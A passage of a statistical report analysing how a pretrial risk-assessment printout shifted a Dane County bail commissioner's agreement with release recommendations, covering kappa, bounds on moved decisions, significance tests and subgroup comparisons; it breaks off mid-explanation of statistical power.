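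Other statistics define chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets pₑ to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the judge's cash bail rate and the recommendation's. For the minor charges, pₑ falls to 0.11 and AC1 is 0.89. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a study of agreement between annotators, Konstantinidis, Le and Gao recommended AC1 when one outcome dominates and samples are small. Vach and Gerke objected that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model, so the two statistics estimate different things.

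*Multi-Label Agreement* also stresses that "chance" agreement is never observed directly, but is calculated from a model of how people would decide without real agreement. A randomised experiment doesn't need such a model, because agreement in the withheld group is the baseline. In the example, that baseline is 64 percent, ten points higher than the lottery's 54 percent, and the printout did not cause the difference.

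Comparing kappa between the two groups can mislead. When the printout makes the invented judge more lenient with everyone, agreement stays at 64 percent, but kappa falls from 0.21 to 0.17 because the judge orders fewer cash bails, which raises chance agreement from 54.4 to 56.8 percent. The plain difference in agreement rates is easier to interpret as the effect of showing a score.

### How many decisions moved

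A shift of 8 points is a net result, so the printout may have changed more than 8 decisions in 100. For example, it may have moved 20 towards the recommendation and 12 away from it.

The two agreement rates do put limits on the number. Every case falls into one of four groups:

- The judge would match the recommendation with or without the printout (share s).
- The judge would match it only with the printout, so the printout moves the decision towards the recommendation (share t).
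- The judge would match it only without the printout, so the printout moves the decision away (share a).
- The judge would not match it either way.

Let p₁ be the agreement rate with the printout and p₀ the rate without it. Then p₁ = s + t and p₀ = s + a. Subtracting one from the other gives:

p₁ − p₀ = t − a

Since a can't be negative, t is at least p₁ − p₀, and it can't be below zero either. For the upper limit, every decision that moves towards the recommendation would have been a mismatch without the printout, so t can't exceed 1 − p₀. Every such decision is also a match with the printout, so t can't exceed p₁. Together:

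max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ t ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

When judges agree with the recommendation in 72 percent of cases with the printout and 64 percent without it, the printout moves between 8 and 36 percent of decisions towards the recommendation (t). At the low end, it moves none away. At the high end, it also moves 28 percent away, reversing 64 percent of decisions in total. A working judge seems unlikely to be that changeable, but the two rates alone can't rule it out.

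Applying the same limits separately to each recommendation narrows the range a little. When the recommendation is cash bail, matches rise from 16 to 20 out of 40, so between 4 and 20 decisions moved towards it. When it is a signature bond, matches rise from 48 to 52 out of 60. Only 12 of those cases were mismatches at first, so between 4 and 12 decisions moved towards it. In total, between 8 and 32 decisions moved towards the recommendation.

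To reach a single number, a researcher would have to assume that the printout never moves a decision away from the recommendation, so that a = 0 and t = 8. This assumption is probably close to the truth in most cases, but it can fail. A judge might see a recommendation of a signature bond, read that the person scored 4 out of 6 on both scales, and decide that the case was too borderline for one. A defender who receives the printout before the hearing may prepare a good argument against the recommendation. So it is safer to treat the shift as the smallest share of decisions that the printout could have moved towards the recommendation, leaving aside chance and spillover.

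### A score with no recommendation

Agreement can only be defined by comparing a judge's decision with a recommendation. If a judge sees only a score from 1 to 6, a signature bond doesn't match or contradict a 4 until somebody decides what to recommend for that score. A researcher could choose a cut-off, but the measured agreement depends heavily on that choice.

Suppose the invented arrestees have a single score each, and the recommendations so far came from a cut-off at 5.

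| Score | Cases in each group | Cash bail in withheld group | Cash bail in shown group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 8 | 9 |

If scores of 5 or higher count as a recommendation for cash bail, agreement rises from 64 to 72 percent, as before. If scores of 4 or higher count, it rises from 56 to 60 percent, and if only a 6 counts, it rises from 73 to 75 percent. The same 200 decisions therefore produce a shift of 8, 4 or 2 points, depending on the cut-off. Researchers should choose the cut-off before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the largest shift.

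Agreement can also be measured without a cut-off, by testing whether the judge's orders follow the score more closely when the judge sees it. In the withheld group, people who got cash bail scored on average 1.1 points higher than those who got a signature bond. In the shown group, the gap was 1.5 points. This method avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it doesn't give the number of decisions that matched the score.

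For Dane County, Imai and colleagues plotted the judge's orders against the scores. Orders varied little across the lower FTA and NCA scores, but higher scores went with harsher orders whether or not the judge had the printout. This pattern alone therefore can't show that the scores influenced the judge.

### Cash bail of a few dollars

M counts cash bail of $50 the same as cash bail of $50,000. If the four extra cash bail orders in the invented shown group were all for $50, and all four people paid and went home that afternoon, half of the 8-point shift would have made little difference to anyone. But people who can't raise even a small sum, such as the $300 the prosecution asked for in the hearing that PBS Wisconsin covered, stay in jail.

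Researchers could record the bail amounts and give partial credit. If they numbered the four levels of Dane County's full DMF from 0 (signature bond) to 3 (the highest band of cash bail), agreement could be 1 − |D − A|/3. An order of $300 where the DMF recommended more than $2,500 would then score one third, but it is a full match under M. But this formula treats all the steps as equal, and the step from a signature bond to cash bail may matter more than the others.

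Imai and colleagues divided the judge's cash bail orders by size, at $1,000. That cut falls inside the DMF's middle band, so it can't show whether an order was in the recommended band. They also describe an order of exactly $1,000 as large in the text but count it as small in their table. This could matter because judges tend to favour round numbers like $1,000.

### Where to divide the recommendations

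Imai and colleagues explain that they reduced the four-level recommendation to two categories, signature bond and cash bail, because its distribution was skewed. But a recommendation of modest cash bail is arguably closer to a signature bond than to bail of thousands of dollars.

Suppose that 15 of the 40 cash bail recommendations in the invented example are for modest sums, and that the judge orders cash bail in 4 of those cases without the printout and in 6 with it. If a researcher counts these 15 as cash bail recommendations, matches among them rise from 4 to 6 with the printout. If the researcher groups them with signature bonds instead, matches fall from 11 to 9. This regrouping reduces the overall shift in agreement from 8 points to 4, even though the judge's decisions are the same under both groupings.

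Imai and colleagues counted modest sums as cash bail, which is the better choice here. A judge who orders $300 when the recommendation is modest cash bail has followed the recommendation, but the alternative would count that as a mismatch. Separating signature bonds from cash bail also matches the main choice a commissioner makes at the hearing.

The recommendation doesn't depend on the risk score alone, which makes agreement with it harder to interpret. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* compared the rules that 29 Indiana counties used to turn scores from the same risk tool into recommendations. The rules differed in structure and gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk score. The study estimates that if judges followed recommendations at typical rates, risk assessments would explain only 20 to 36 percent of the variability in decisions. A judge who follows such a recommendation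 may be agreeing mostly with how the county's rules weigh the charge.

Dane County's DMF similarly recommended cash bail automatically for certain serious violent offenses. Judges would probably set cash bail in many of those cases anyway, which raises the agreement rate in both groups and leaves less room for the score to change it. Ben-Michael and colleagues excluded every case with an automatic recommendation when they studied how to improve the recommendation rule. They also note that the DMF has since changed, so the same decisions by the same judge could produce a different agreement rate under the newer version.

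## How far agreement moved in Dane County

The 5.6-point shift comes from eight counts of first hearings. Ben-Michael and colleagues sorted the 1,891 hearings by the recommendation, the judge's order, and whether the judge had the printout.

| Recommendation | Judge's order | Withheld group (943 cases) | Shown group (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
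| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| **All matches** | | **659 (69.9%)** | **716 (75.5%)** |

The first two rows count the decisions that matched the recommendation. The judge matched 69.9 percent of the recommendations without seeing them and 75.5 percent with the printout, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Both rates, and the other rates below that come from these counts, are this report's own calculations. The researchers' public code, *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, calculates the shift the same way.

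These data come from the trial's first year. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in September 2025, twenty months after the final report on the trial, but they still used the interim dataset, which they say covers around 40 percent of the enrolled cases. They ask readers to treat their results as an illustration of a statistical method, not as the trial's final analysis. The shift in agreement is a simple subtraction that doesn't depend on that method, but it could still be different in the full thirty months of data.

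### A misplaced 70 percent

The judge went against the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases where the printout was withheld, 24.5 percent where it was shown, and 27.3 percent overall. In a passage about decisions both with and without the printout, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the rate as slightly more than 30 percent, but that is the rate for the withheld group alone.

*Man and machine* seems to have run into this problem. The review says that judges in the treatment group followed the PSA's recommendations 70 percent of the time. That is the rate for the withheld group. The rate for the treatment group, where judges were shown the PSA, was 75.5 percent. The 70 percent figure most likely comes from subtracting the paper's 30 percent from 100.

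The review's error of about five percentage points is nearly as large as the effect of the printout on agreement. A reader who compared the review's 70 percent with the withheld group's 69.9 percent would conclude that the printout made no difference. "Followed" is also the wrong word for the withheld group, because the judge saw no recommendation in those cases.

### What 5.6 points amounts to

The judge matched 716 of the 948 recommendations in the shown group. At the withheld group's rate, the judge would have matched about 662, so the printouts account for a net gain of about 54 matches in a year. The judge decided these cases on 274 dates, so the gain was about one extra match for every five days of hearings.

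The judge disagreed with 30.1 percent of the recommendations when he couldn't see them. When he had read the printout and the lawyers had argued about the scores, he disagreed with 24.5 percent. The printout reduced disagreement by 5.6 points, or about 19 percent.

Much of the 69.9 percent baseline agreement comes from signature bonds being so common. In the withheld group, a judge who ordered a signature bond for everyone would have matched 63.5 percent of the recommendations, only 6.4 points below the real judge's rate. In the shown group, the same rule would have matched 64.7 percent, 10.9 points below the real judge's rate.

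Cohen's kappa gives a similar picture. In the withheld group, the recommendation was cash bail in 36.5 percent of cases and the judge ordered it in 25.2 percent. If the two were unrelated, they would both come out as cash bail in 0.365 × 0.252, or 9.2 percent of cases, and both as a signature bond in 0.635 × 0.748, or 47.5 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 56.7 percent, and

κ = (0.699 − 0.567) / (1 − 0.567) ≈ 0.30

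In the shown group, chance agreement is 57.1 percent and kappa is about 0.43. The judge's overall use of cash bail hardly changed, and chance agreement is nearly the same in both groups, so the rise in kappa reflects a closer match between the judge's orders and the recommendations.

The judge's decisions can differ from the DMF's recommendations because the judge orders cash bail less often or because the judge orders it for different people. In the withheld group, the DMF recommended cash bail in 344 cases and the judge ordered it in 238. Even if all 238 orders had gone to people with a cash bail recommendation, there would have been 106 mismatches. The actual number was 284. The other 178 arose because the judge ordered cash bail for 89 people with a signature bond recommendation, so 89 more people with a cash bail recommendation received a signature bond.

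The same calculation for the shown group gives 92 mismatches from the judge's lower use of cash bail and 140 from the choice of who received it. Most of the fall in total disagreement, from 284 to 232, came from the choice of people. The drop from 106 to 92 in the other kind of mismatch was mostly due to chance, because the shown group happened to have nine fewer cash bail recommendations. The judge ordered cash bail about as rarely in the shown group as in the other group, but more of those orders went to people for whom the DMF recommended it.

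### Which decisions changed

The split by recommendation shows this directly.

| Recommendation | Cash bail ordered, withheld group | Cash bail ordered, shown group | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| **All cases** | **238 of 943 (25.2%)** | **243 of 948 (25.6%)** | **+0.4 points** |

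Both changes are towards the recommendation. Each rests on only part of the data, so each is less certain than the total.

Among 1,000 arrestees with the same mix of recommendations as the two groups combined, 359 would have a recommendation of cash bail and 641 a recommendation of a signature bond. The judge would order cash bail for about 155 of the 359 without the printout and about 185 with it, an increase of 30 in line with the recommendation. Among the 641, the judge would order cash bail against the recommendation for about 95 people without the printout and about 73 with it, a decrease of 22.

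Those 52 people account for 5.2 of the 5.6 points. The other 0.4 arose because the judge matches signature bond recommendations far more often than cash bail ones, and the group whose scores the judge saw had, by chance, a slightly larger share of signature bond recommendations. That difference is well within the margin of error, so about 5 points is as fair a summary of the first year as 5.6.

The printout raised the judge's agreement with cash bail recommendations by more than twice as many percentage points as his agreement with the more lenient signature bond recommendations. But he disagreed with cash bail recommendations much more often to begin with. The printout removed about 15 percent of the mismatches where the recommendation was cash bail, and about 23 percent where it was a signature bond. Neither measure suggests that the printout mostly made the judge stricter or mostly made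 him more lenient.

The judge still overrode cash bail recommendations much more often than signature bond recommendations. When he had the printout, he ordered a signature bond for 162 of the 335 people recommended for cash bail (48 percent), and cash bail for 70 of the 613 people recommended for a signature bond (11 percent). His overrides could give some reassurance to the public defenders who feared before the trial that an algorithm would take over from the judge, at least on the decisions that would cost their clients money.

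Some of the overrides may reflect Wisconsin law, since a cash bail recommendation could be based on the NCA score alone. The eight counts don't separate those recommendations from the ones based on the FTA score, so they can't show how many of the 162 overrides were due to the law.

### Why the first analysis found little impact

Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed almost the same data and concluded that the PSA had "little overall impact on the judge's decisions". This is consistent with a 5.6-point rise in agreement because they measured the PSA's effect on the decisions themselves, not on how often the decisions agreed with it.

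For their estimate, they compared how often the judge gave each kind of order in the two groups, regardless of the recommendation. They split cash bail into smaller and larger amounts at $1,000.

| Judge's order | Withheld group | Shown group |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| Smaller cash bail | 132 (14.0%) | 130 (13.7%) |
| Larger cash bail | 106 (11.2%) | 113 (11.9%) |

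Every row of this table changes by less than one percentage point. The increase of 30 cash bail orders per 1,000 people and the decrease of 22 fall in the same rows, so they nearly cancel out. The printout changed who received severe orders, but the overall severity of the judge's orders stayed about the same.

Imai and colleagues write that a helpful score should lead the judge to set little or no bail for safe people and more for risky ones, and that whether it does can't be determined from the average effect. They then sorted arrestees by how they would behave after release. Nobody observes this directly, so sorting by it requires several further assumptions. Sorting by the recommendation requires none of them, because the assessors recorded it in every case. But it answers a narrower question, since someone recommended for cash bail isn't necessarily risky.

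They also described the overall difference in their chart of the judge's orders as small, with some differences in particular subgroups. That description is fair, since the bars differ by eight points for cash bail recommendations and by three for signature bond recommendations. The later paper mainly added a single number for how far agreement moved.

The choice of measure matters for anyone who reads only one of the two papers. County officials who adopted the PSA hoping to reduce the use of cash bail would care most about the first result, and it would disappoint them. The second would matter more to officials who were content with how often judges required cash bail but thought they were requiring it of the wrong people.

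### How many decisions the printout could have moved

The judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the printout and 75.5 percent with it. Leaving aside chance and spillover, the 5.6-point difference is the share of decisions that the printout moved towards the recommendation minus the share it moved away. The share moved towards it could be anywhere from 5.6 to 30.1 percent. The upper limit is hard to believe, because the printout would also have had to move 24.5 percent of decisions away, reversing more than half of the judge's orders.

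Calculating the limits separately for each recommendation lowers the upper end of the range slightly. The printout could have changed at most 14.9 percent of decisions where the recommendation was a signature bond, and at most 51.6 percent where it was cash bail. Weighting the limits by the number of cases gives an overall range of about 5 to 28 percent. More cases from the same trial would make the agreement rates more precise but would not narrow this range much.

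### Men and women, white and non-white arrestees

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated the change in agreement separately by race and by sex. They report that judges agreed with the recommendations more often when they saw them, "especially for white and male arrestees".

These results don't establish that the printout affected the judge differently depending on the defendant's sex or race. The dataset includes 1,491 men but only 400 women, so the estimate for women has roughly twice the chance error of the estimate for men. A smaller shift among women could easily be due to chance. The white and non-white groups are closer in size (1,003 and 888), but each has only about half the data.

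If the difference between men and women is real, the counts in Imai and colleagues' paper suggest one way it could have arisen. Among women, the judge ordered cash bail in 41 of 196 cases (20.9 percent) without the printout and 33 of 204 (16.2 percent) with it. Among men, the rate rose slightly, from 26.4 to 28.2 percent. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men who seemed risky.

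General leniency of that kind changes the agreement rate little, while greater strictness limited to high-risk men mostly raises it. So the printout could have influenced decisions about women as much as those about men, even though the agreement rate rose mainly for men.

But this explanation rests on very few cases, so it would be unwise to rely much on it. The whole fall among women comes from the 154 non-white women, for whom the judge ordered cash bail in 17 of 81 cases without the printout and 6 of 73 with it. For white women, the rate was about 21 percent either way.

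### The full thirty months

The final report covers all the cases the county randomised from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Danser and colleagues conclude in their summary that the PSA and the DMF moved the commissioner's decisions towards the recommendations, and that the changes were statistically significant but modest. When the commissioner had the printout, people with higher scores got cash bail more often, those with the highest scores got larger amounts, and those with lower scores got more lenient orders.

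These results show the same opposite movements as in the first year, in a dataset more than twice as large. They also make it less likely that the 5.6 points was a novelty effect, where the commissioner paid attention to a new form for a few months and then ignored it.

The summary gives one detailed example, for people with an NCA score of 5.

| Order, people with an NCA score of 5 | Withheld group | Shown group | Difference |
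|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% | −13 points |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% | +11 points |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% | +2 points |

Under the simplified DMF rule, an NCA score of 5 always leads to a recommendation of cash bail, so the share of people with that score who were given cash bail is also the rate of agreement. It rose from 42 to 55 percent, or 13 points (own arithmetic). In the first-year data, agreement rose by 8.3 points among everyone with a cash bail recommendation.

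The two figures don't show that the effect grew over time, because they describe different groups of people. The cash bail recommendations in the first-year data cover people charged with serious violent offenses and people with the highest scores, and the judge may well have set cash bail for many of them with or without a printout. Someone with an NCA score of 5 is just above the cutoff, so the printout may be more likely to change the decision. Danser and colleagues also chose this score as an illustration, and because authors tend to pick clear examples, the shifts at other scores could be smaller.

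This example is slightly uncomfortable because the risk of a new arrest was not supposed to be a reason for requiring cash bail. Many people with a high NCA score also have a high FTA score, since missed hearings and pending charges add points to both, so the commissioner may have had a lawful reason for the extra cash bail. But when someone's FTA score was low, following the recommendation may have meant setting cash bail for a reason the statute did not allow.

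Nearly all the extra cash bail was for $500 or less. Orders above $500 rose by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The printout seems mainly to have moved some people from signature bonds to small cash bail, though the percentages would be the same if some people had moved from signature bonds to large sums and others from large sums to small ones.

The studies also define small cash bail differently. Danser and colleagues set the limit at $500, where the DMF's lowest band of cash bail ends, while Imai and colleagues set it at $1,000. Cash bail of $750 is therefore high in the final report but small in the earlier paper. As a result, the 11-point rise in low cash bail can't be compared with the first-year figures for smaller cash bail, which hardly changed. Both studies draw the same line between a signature bond and any cash bail, so those results can be compared.

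Danser and colleagues' summary doesn't include an overall agreement rate. The rate can't be calculated from the signature bond figures for one score, because that would require the same figures for every recommendation and the number of cases in each. The 5.6-point figure is therefore still based only on the first year, though the final report supports its direction and modest size.

One concern about the trial is that Hanson learned to guess the missing scores. He may have guessed some, but a gap of 13 points over the whole thirty months makes it unlikely that he soon guessed nearly all of them and acted on his guesses.

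## Testing whether the shift is more than chance

Random assignment almost always leaves some gap between the two agreement rates, even if the printout has no effect. A significance test compares the observed gap of 5.6 points with the gaps that chance alone would usually produce.

Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2.0 points for the shift, and *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 9.7 points. Unless a source is named, the test results and power figures below are this report's own calculations from the published counts and standard errors.

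### From two agreement rates to a z-score

The judge matched 716 of 948 recommendations in the shown group (p₁ = 0.755) and 659 of 943 in the withheld group (p₀ = 0.699). The chance variation in a rate p over n cases has variance p(1 − p)/n, so it shrinks as the number of cases grows. The two groups contain different cases, so their variances add up:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀] = √(0.000195 + 0.000223) ≈ 0.020

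The researchers' own function, in *R/ability_agreement.R*, uses this formula with a small-sample correction that makes no visible difference in groups of this size.

Dividing the shift by its standard error gives the z-score:

z = 0.0564 / 0.0205 ≈ 2.8

If the true shift were zero, z would very nearly follow the bell-shaped normal curve in a trial this large. It would be more than 1.96 from zero, in either direction, 5 percent of the time, and at least as far from zero as the z observed here about 0.6 percent of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.006, which is below the 0.05 threshold researchers conventionally use to call a result "statistically significant".

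The confidence interval uses the same standard error, so 5.6 plus or minus 1.96 × 2.05 gives a range of 1.6 to 9.7 points. Among the 948 shown cases, the printouts would account for about 15 extra matches at the low end and just over 90 at the high end. The trial therefore gives good evidence that agreement rose, but only a rough idea of how much.

### What a p-value of 0.006 means

Suppose the printout had no effect and researchers ran the same trial 1,000 times. In about 6 of those trials, chance alone would produce a gap, in either direction, at least as large as the one in Dane County.

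The calculation assumes that the printout has no effect, so the 0.6 percent figure is not the probability that this assumption is true. To work out that probability, we would need to know how plausible an effect was before the trial.

If 1,000 courts each tested a new form and only 100 of the forms really changed agreement, trials with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change would give significant results for 80 of those 100 forms. About 45 of the other 900 trials would also give significant results, since 5 percent of them would do so by chance. More than a third of the significant results (45 of 125) would then be false alarms. If 900 of the forms changed agreement instead, fewer than 1 percent of the significant results would be false alarms.

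Dane County is more like the second case. The commissioner used the printout so openly at hearings that it would be surprising if it had no effect at all on his orders.

A small p-value also doesn't mean the effect is large. In a trial with 200,000 cases in each group, a shift of half a percentage point would have a p-value below 0.001, though few people would notice the difference in court.

### Reshuffling the printouts

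A randomisation test reaches a p-value without the normal curve. It is easiest to follow with very few cases.

Suppose a judge decides eight cases, four with the printout and four without. The judge matches the recommendation in all four shown cases but in only one withheld case, a gap of 75 percentage points. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cases get the printout. If the printout changes nothing, the judge would match the recommendation in the same five cases whichever four were chosen. In 10 of the 70 choices, the gap would be 75 points in one direction or the other. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or about 0.14, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance.

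For Dane County, the test works like this:

1. Write each of the 1,891 cases on a card, marked "match" or "mismatch". There are 1,375 matches and 516 mismatches.
2. Shuffle the cards. Deal 948 into a pile labelled "shown" and the other 943 into a pile labelled "withheld".
3. Calculate the agreement rate in each pile and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Count how often the gap is at least 5.6 points in either direction.

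On average, the "shown" pile would contain about 689 matches, and the number would typically vary by about 10 from one shuffle to the next. The real shown group had 716. A standard formula (the hypergeometric distribution) gives the exact share of shuffles that would be at least this lopsided. It is about 6 in 1,000, the same as the p-value from the z-test.

The randomisation test needs fewer assumptions than the analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which assumes that the cases are independent draws from a larger population. Cases in a real court aren't quite independent, because two people arrested in the same fight may appear on the same afternoon and a strict prosecutor may work for a whole week. The randomisation test keeps the 1,891 cases as they were, however they are related, and varies only which of them received the printouts.

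It also tests the stricter hypothesis that the printouts didn't change whether the decision matched in any case. Rejecting this hypothesis shows that the printouts affected at least some decisions, but the size of the average effect still has to come from the estimate and its interval. Spillover can't cause a false positive here either, as long as the hypothesis also rules out effects on decisions in other cases.

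The test needs to copy the way the county assigned the printouts, and shuffling cards only approximates it. The county used the last digit of the case number, so two consecutive numbers always fell in different groups. If similar cases tend to get neighbouring numbers, this rule balances the groups better than shuffling does, so the shuffled gaps would be a little too large, and so would the p-value. A researcher with the case numbers could check this by reshuffling only within pairs of neighbouring cases.

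### The chi-square test

The chi-square test compares the actual counts with those expected if the printout made no difference. Across both groups, the judge's decisions matched 72.7 percent of the recommendations. Applying that rate to each group gives the expected counts.

| | Actual | Expected with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shown, match | 716 | 689.3 |
| Shown, mismatch | 232 | 258.7 |
| Withheld, match | 659 | 685.7 |
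| Withheld, mismatch | 284 | 257.3 |

Each actual count differs from the expected one by 26.7. Squaring that difference, dividing it by each expected count in turn and adding up the four results gives a chi-square of 7.59, with a p-value of about 0.006. (Some software applies a correction that gives 7.31 and 0.007.)

With two groups and two outcomes, the chi-square statistic is the square of a z-score whose standard error uses the combined agreement rate. All three tests use the same four counts to test nearly the same thing, so a chi-square result that matches the other two is no extra evidence.

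### Adjusting for the mix of recommendations

By chance, the shown group had slightly fewer cash bail recommendations, with a gap of 1.2 percentage points (standard error 2.2). The judge matched only 47 percent of cash bail recommendations, against 87 percent of signature bond recommendations, so we would expect slightly higher agreement in the shown group even if showing the score had no effect.

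To remove it, a researcher can calculate the shift separately for each kind of recommendation and then combine the two shifts, using the same weights for both groups. Over the whole dataset, 35.9 percent of recommendations were for cash bail and 64.1 percent for a signature bond:

Adjusted shift = 0.359 × 8.3 + 0.641 × 3.4 ≈ 5.2 points

| | Shift in agreement | Standard error | z | p | 95% interval |
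|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended | 8.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.03 | 0.8 to 15.8 |
| Signature bond recommended | 3.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.08 | −0.4 to 7.2 |
| Both, adjusted | 5.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.005 | 1.6 to 8.8 |
| Both, unadjusted | 5.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.006 | 1.6 to 9.7 |

The adjusted shift is smaller, but the evidence for it is just as strong because the standard error also fell. Some of the chance variation in the plain comparison came from how many cash bail recommendations each group happened to get, and the adjustment removes that part.

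The evidence of a shift is weaker for each kind of recommendation separately than for both together. The shift for signature bond recommendations isn't significant by the usual standard, and the shift for cash bail recommendations meets that standard only by a modest margin. These results don't show that the printout affected one and not the other. The two shifts differ by 4.9 points with a standard error of 4.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

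Researchers could adjust for many more variables. The public code lists 19, including age, sex, race, the charges, past convictions and the PSA scores. When Ben-Michael and colleagues used them to estimate the printout's effect on errors in the judge's decisions, the standard error fell only from 3.64 to 3.59 points, which hardly justifies the extra work. Adjustment also makes it possible to try several sets of variables and report the one with the smallest p-value. The plain difference requires no choice of variables, so it makes sense that the researchers used it for agreement.

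### Comparing men with women

The researchers' code gives the figures behind the remark by Ben-Michael and colleagues that agreement rose "especially for white and male arrestees".

| Arrestees | Shift in agreement | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 to 11.0 |
| Women | 2.5 | 4.4 | −6.0 to 11.1 |
| White | 7.9 | 2.7 | 2.6 to 13.2 |
| Non-white | 3.0 | 3.1 | −3.1 to 9.0 |

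The shift is significant for men and not for women, but the interval for women contains the whole interval for men. The data are compatible with a larger shift among women than among men, and also with a shift among women in the opposite direction, so they do not show that the printout changed decisions about men only.

Sample sizes alone could explain why the estimate is significant for men but not for women. With only 400 women, even an estimate of 6.5 points, the same as for men, would have had a z-score of about 1.5 and wouldn't have been significant.

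To find out whether the shifts differ, a researcher has to test the difference itself. Statisticians call this an interaction test. Men and women are separate groups of cases, so the variances of the two estimates add up:

z = (6.5 − 2.5) / √(2.3² + 4.4²) = 4.0 / 5.0 ≈ 0.8

The p-value is about 0.42, and the interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 14 points. The difference between white and non-white arrestees is 4.9 points, with a standard error of 4.1, a z-score of 1.2 and a p-value of 0.23. These results support the word "especially" only as a description of these particular cases.

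The results also don't show that the printout affected everyone equally, because the trial was too small to provide much evidence either way. The true difference between men and women would have had to be about 14 points for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

### How many tests the researchers ran

If the printout had no effect, each test would have a 5 percent chance of giving a significant result. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With 14, it is about 51 percent.

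Ben-Michael and colleagues report five agreement shifts: one for everyone and one each for men, women, white arrestees and non-white arrestees. The groups overlap, since every man is also either white or non-white, so the chance of a false alarm is below the 23 percent that five independent tests would give. The Bonferroni correction, a simple and rather strict remedy, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. The overall shift passes with a p-value of 0.006, as do the shifts for men (about 0.005) and white arrestees (under 0.004).

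But researchers have run many more tests than these on the same dataset. Imai and colleagues looked at three sizes of bail order and three later outcomes, and split them by race and sex. They also plotted the judge's orders at each of the 14 possible values of the two scores and the flag. Greiner and colleagues compared the groups on how much bail orders varied, days in jail and several measures of racial fairness. If a researcher counted only 20 of these tests along with the agreement shift, the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.0024, and the shift would not meet it.

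Correcting the significance threshold for every test makes sense if a researcher searched through all the results and picked out the shift in agreement as the most impressive, but it is too strict if agreement was the main question from the start.

Greiner and colleagues list planned comparisons of racial fairness, days in jail, missed hearings and new arrests, "among other things", but they don't name agreement. Ben-Michael and colleagues published the 5.6-point shift in agreement in 2024, after several earlier analyses of the same cases. But agreement is an obvious thing to measure when a judge receives a recommendation, and researchers have few choices in how to calculate it when the recommendation has only two values. The result also plays only a small part in their paper, so it seems unlikely that the researchers went looking for it.

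A test of the overall use of cash bail, which hardly changed, would have given a p-value of about 0.84.

Results for single scores, such as the 13-point fall in signature bonds among people with an NCA score of 5, call for more caution. If researchers test all six levels of a score and describe the one with the largest shift, that shift will probably be exaggerated, because the largest of six noisy estimates tends to be inflated by chance.

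### One commissioner

Nearly all the cases were Commissioner Hanson's, so the standard error of 2.0 points applies to the printout's effect on him. The standard error for its effect on judges in general would be much larger.

Suppose the true shift varies from judge to judge, with a standard deviation of τ. If a trial includes J judges and gives each of them both kinds of cases, the standard error for the average judge's shift is roughly:

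SE = √(τ²/J + σ²)

Here σ is the error from dividing the cases at random, which was 2.0 points in Dane County. Suppose, as an invented example, that τ is 5 points, so a shift of 1 point or 10 would not be unusual for a judge. With one judge, the standard error is √(25 + 4.2), or about 5.4 points, and the 95% interval around 5.6 runs from about −5 to 16. Ten times as many of Hanson's cases would reduce the standard error only to about 5.0 points. If 20 judges had shared the same 1,891 cases, it would have been about 2.3 points.

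Nobody can estimate τ from one judge, so the interval of −5 to 16 is only an illustration. With two or three judges, the estimate of τ would be very uncertain, so the interval would have to be wider. The multiplier of 1.96 rises to about 3.2 with four judges and 12.7 with two.

The judges would also have to be representative of the ones a researcher wants to learn about. Hanson wasn't picked at random. He met with the researchers while they were planning the trial, and he later told them he liked the PSA. A judge who resented the tool might have ignored it or deliberately gone against it.

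Other commissioners may have presided over a few of the hearings in the data, but the background variables in the public code don't include who presided, so they can't be used to test whether the shift was different in those hearings.

### Testing before all the data are in

Testing early results, like this first-year shift, makes a false positive more likely when researchers can stop a trial as soon as they like what they see. If they test once after 40 percent of the cases and again at the end, and claim success if either test is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent.

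This doesn't seem to have happened in Dane County, which extended the trial because case numbers were low. The researchers began receiving the data for their first analysis in the summer of 2019 and were still receiving it in February 2020, after randomisation had ended, so the results of that analysis can't have determined when the trial stopped.

The interim data cover around 40 percent of the trial's cases according to the paper, but half according to the notes to the code. If the remaining cases are similar, the standard error for the whole trial would be about 1.3 points using the first figure and 1.4 using the second. The full-trial shift would probably fall inside the first-year interval, but not necessarily close to 5.6.

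### How small a shift the trial could detect

The power of a test is the chance that it gives a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent.

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true shift were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time. To clear the bar 80 percent of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

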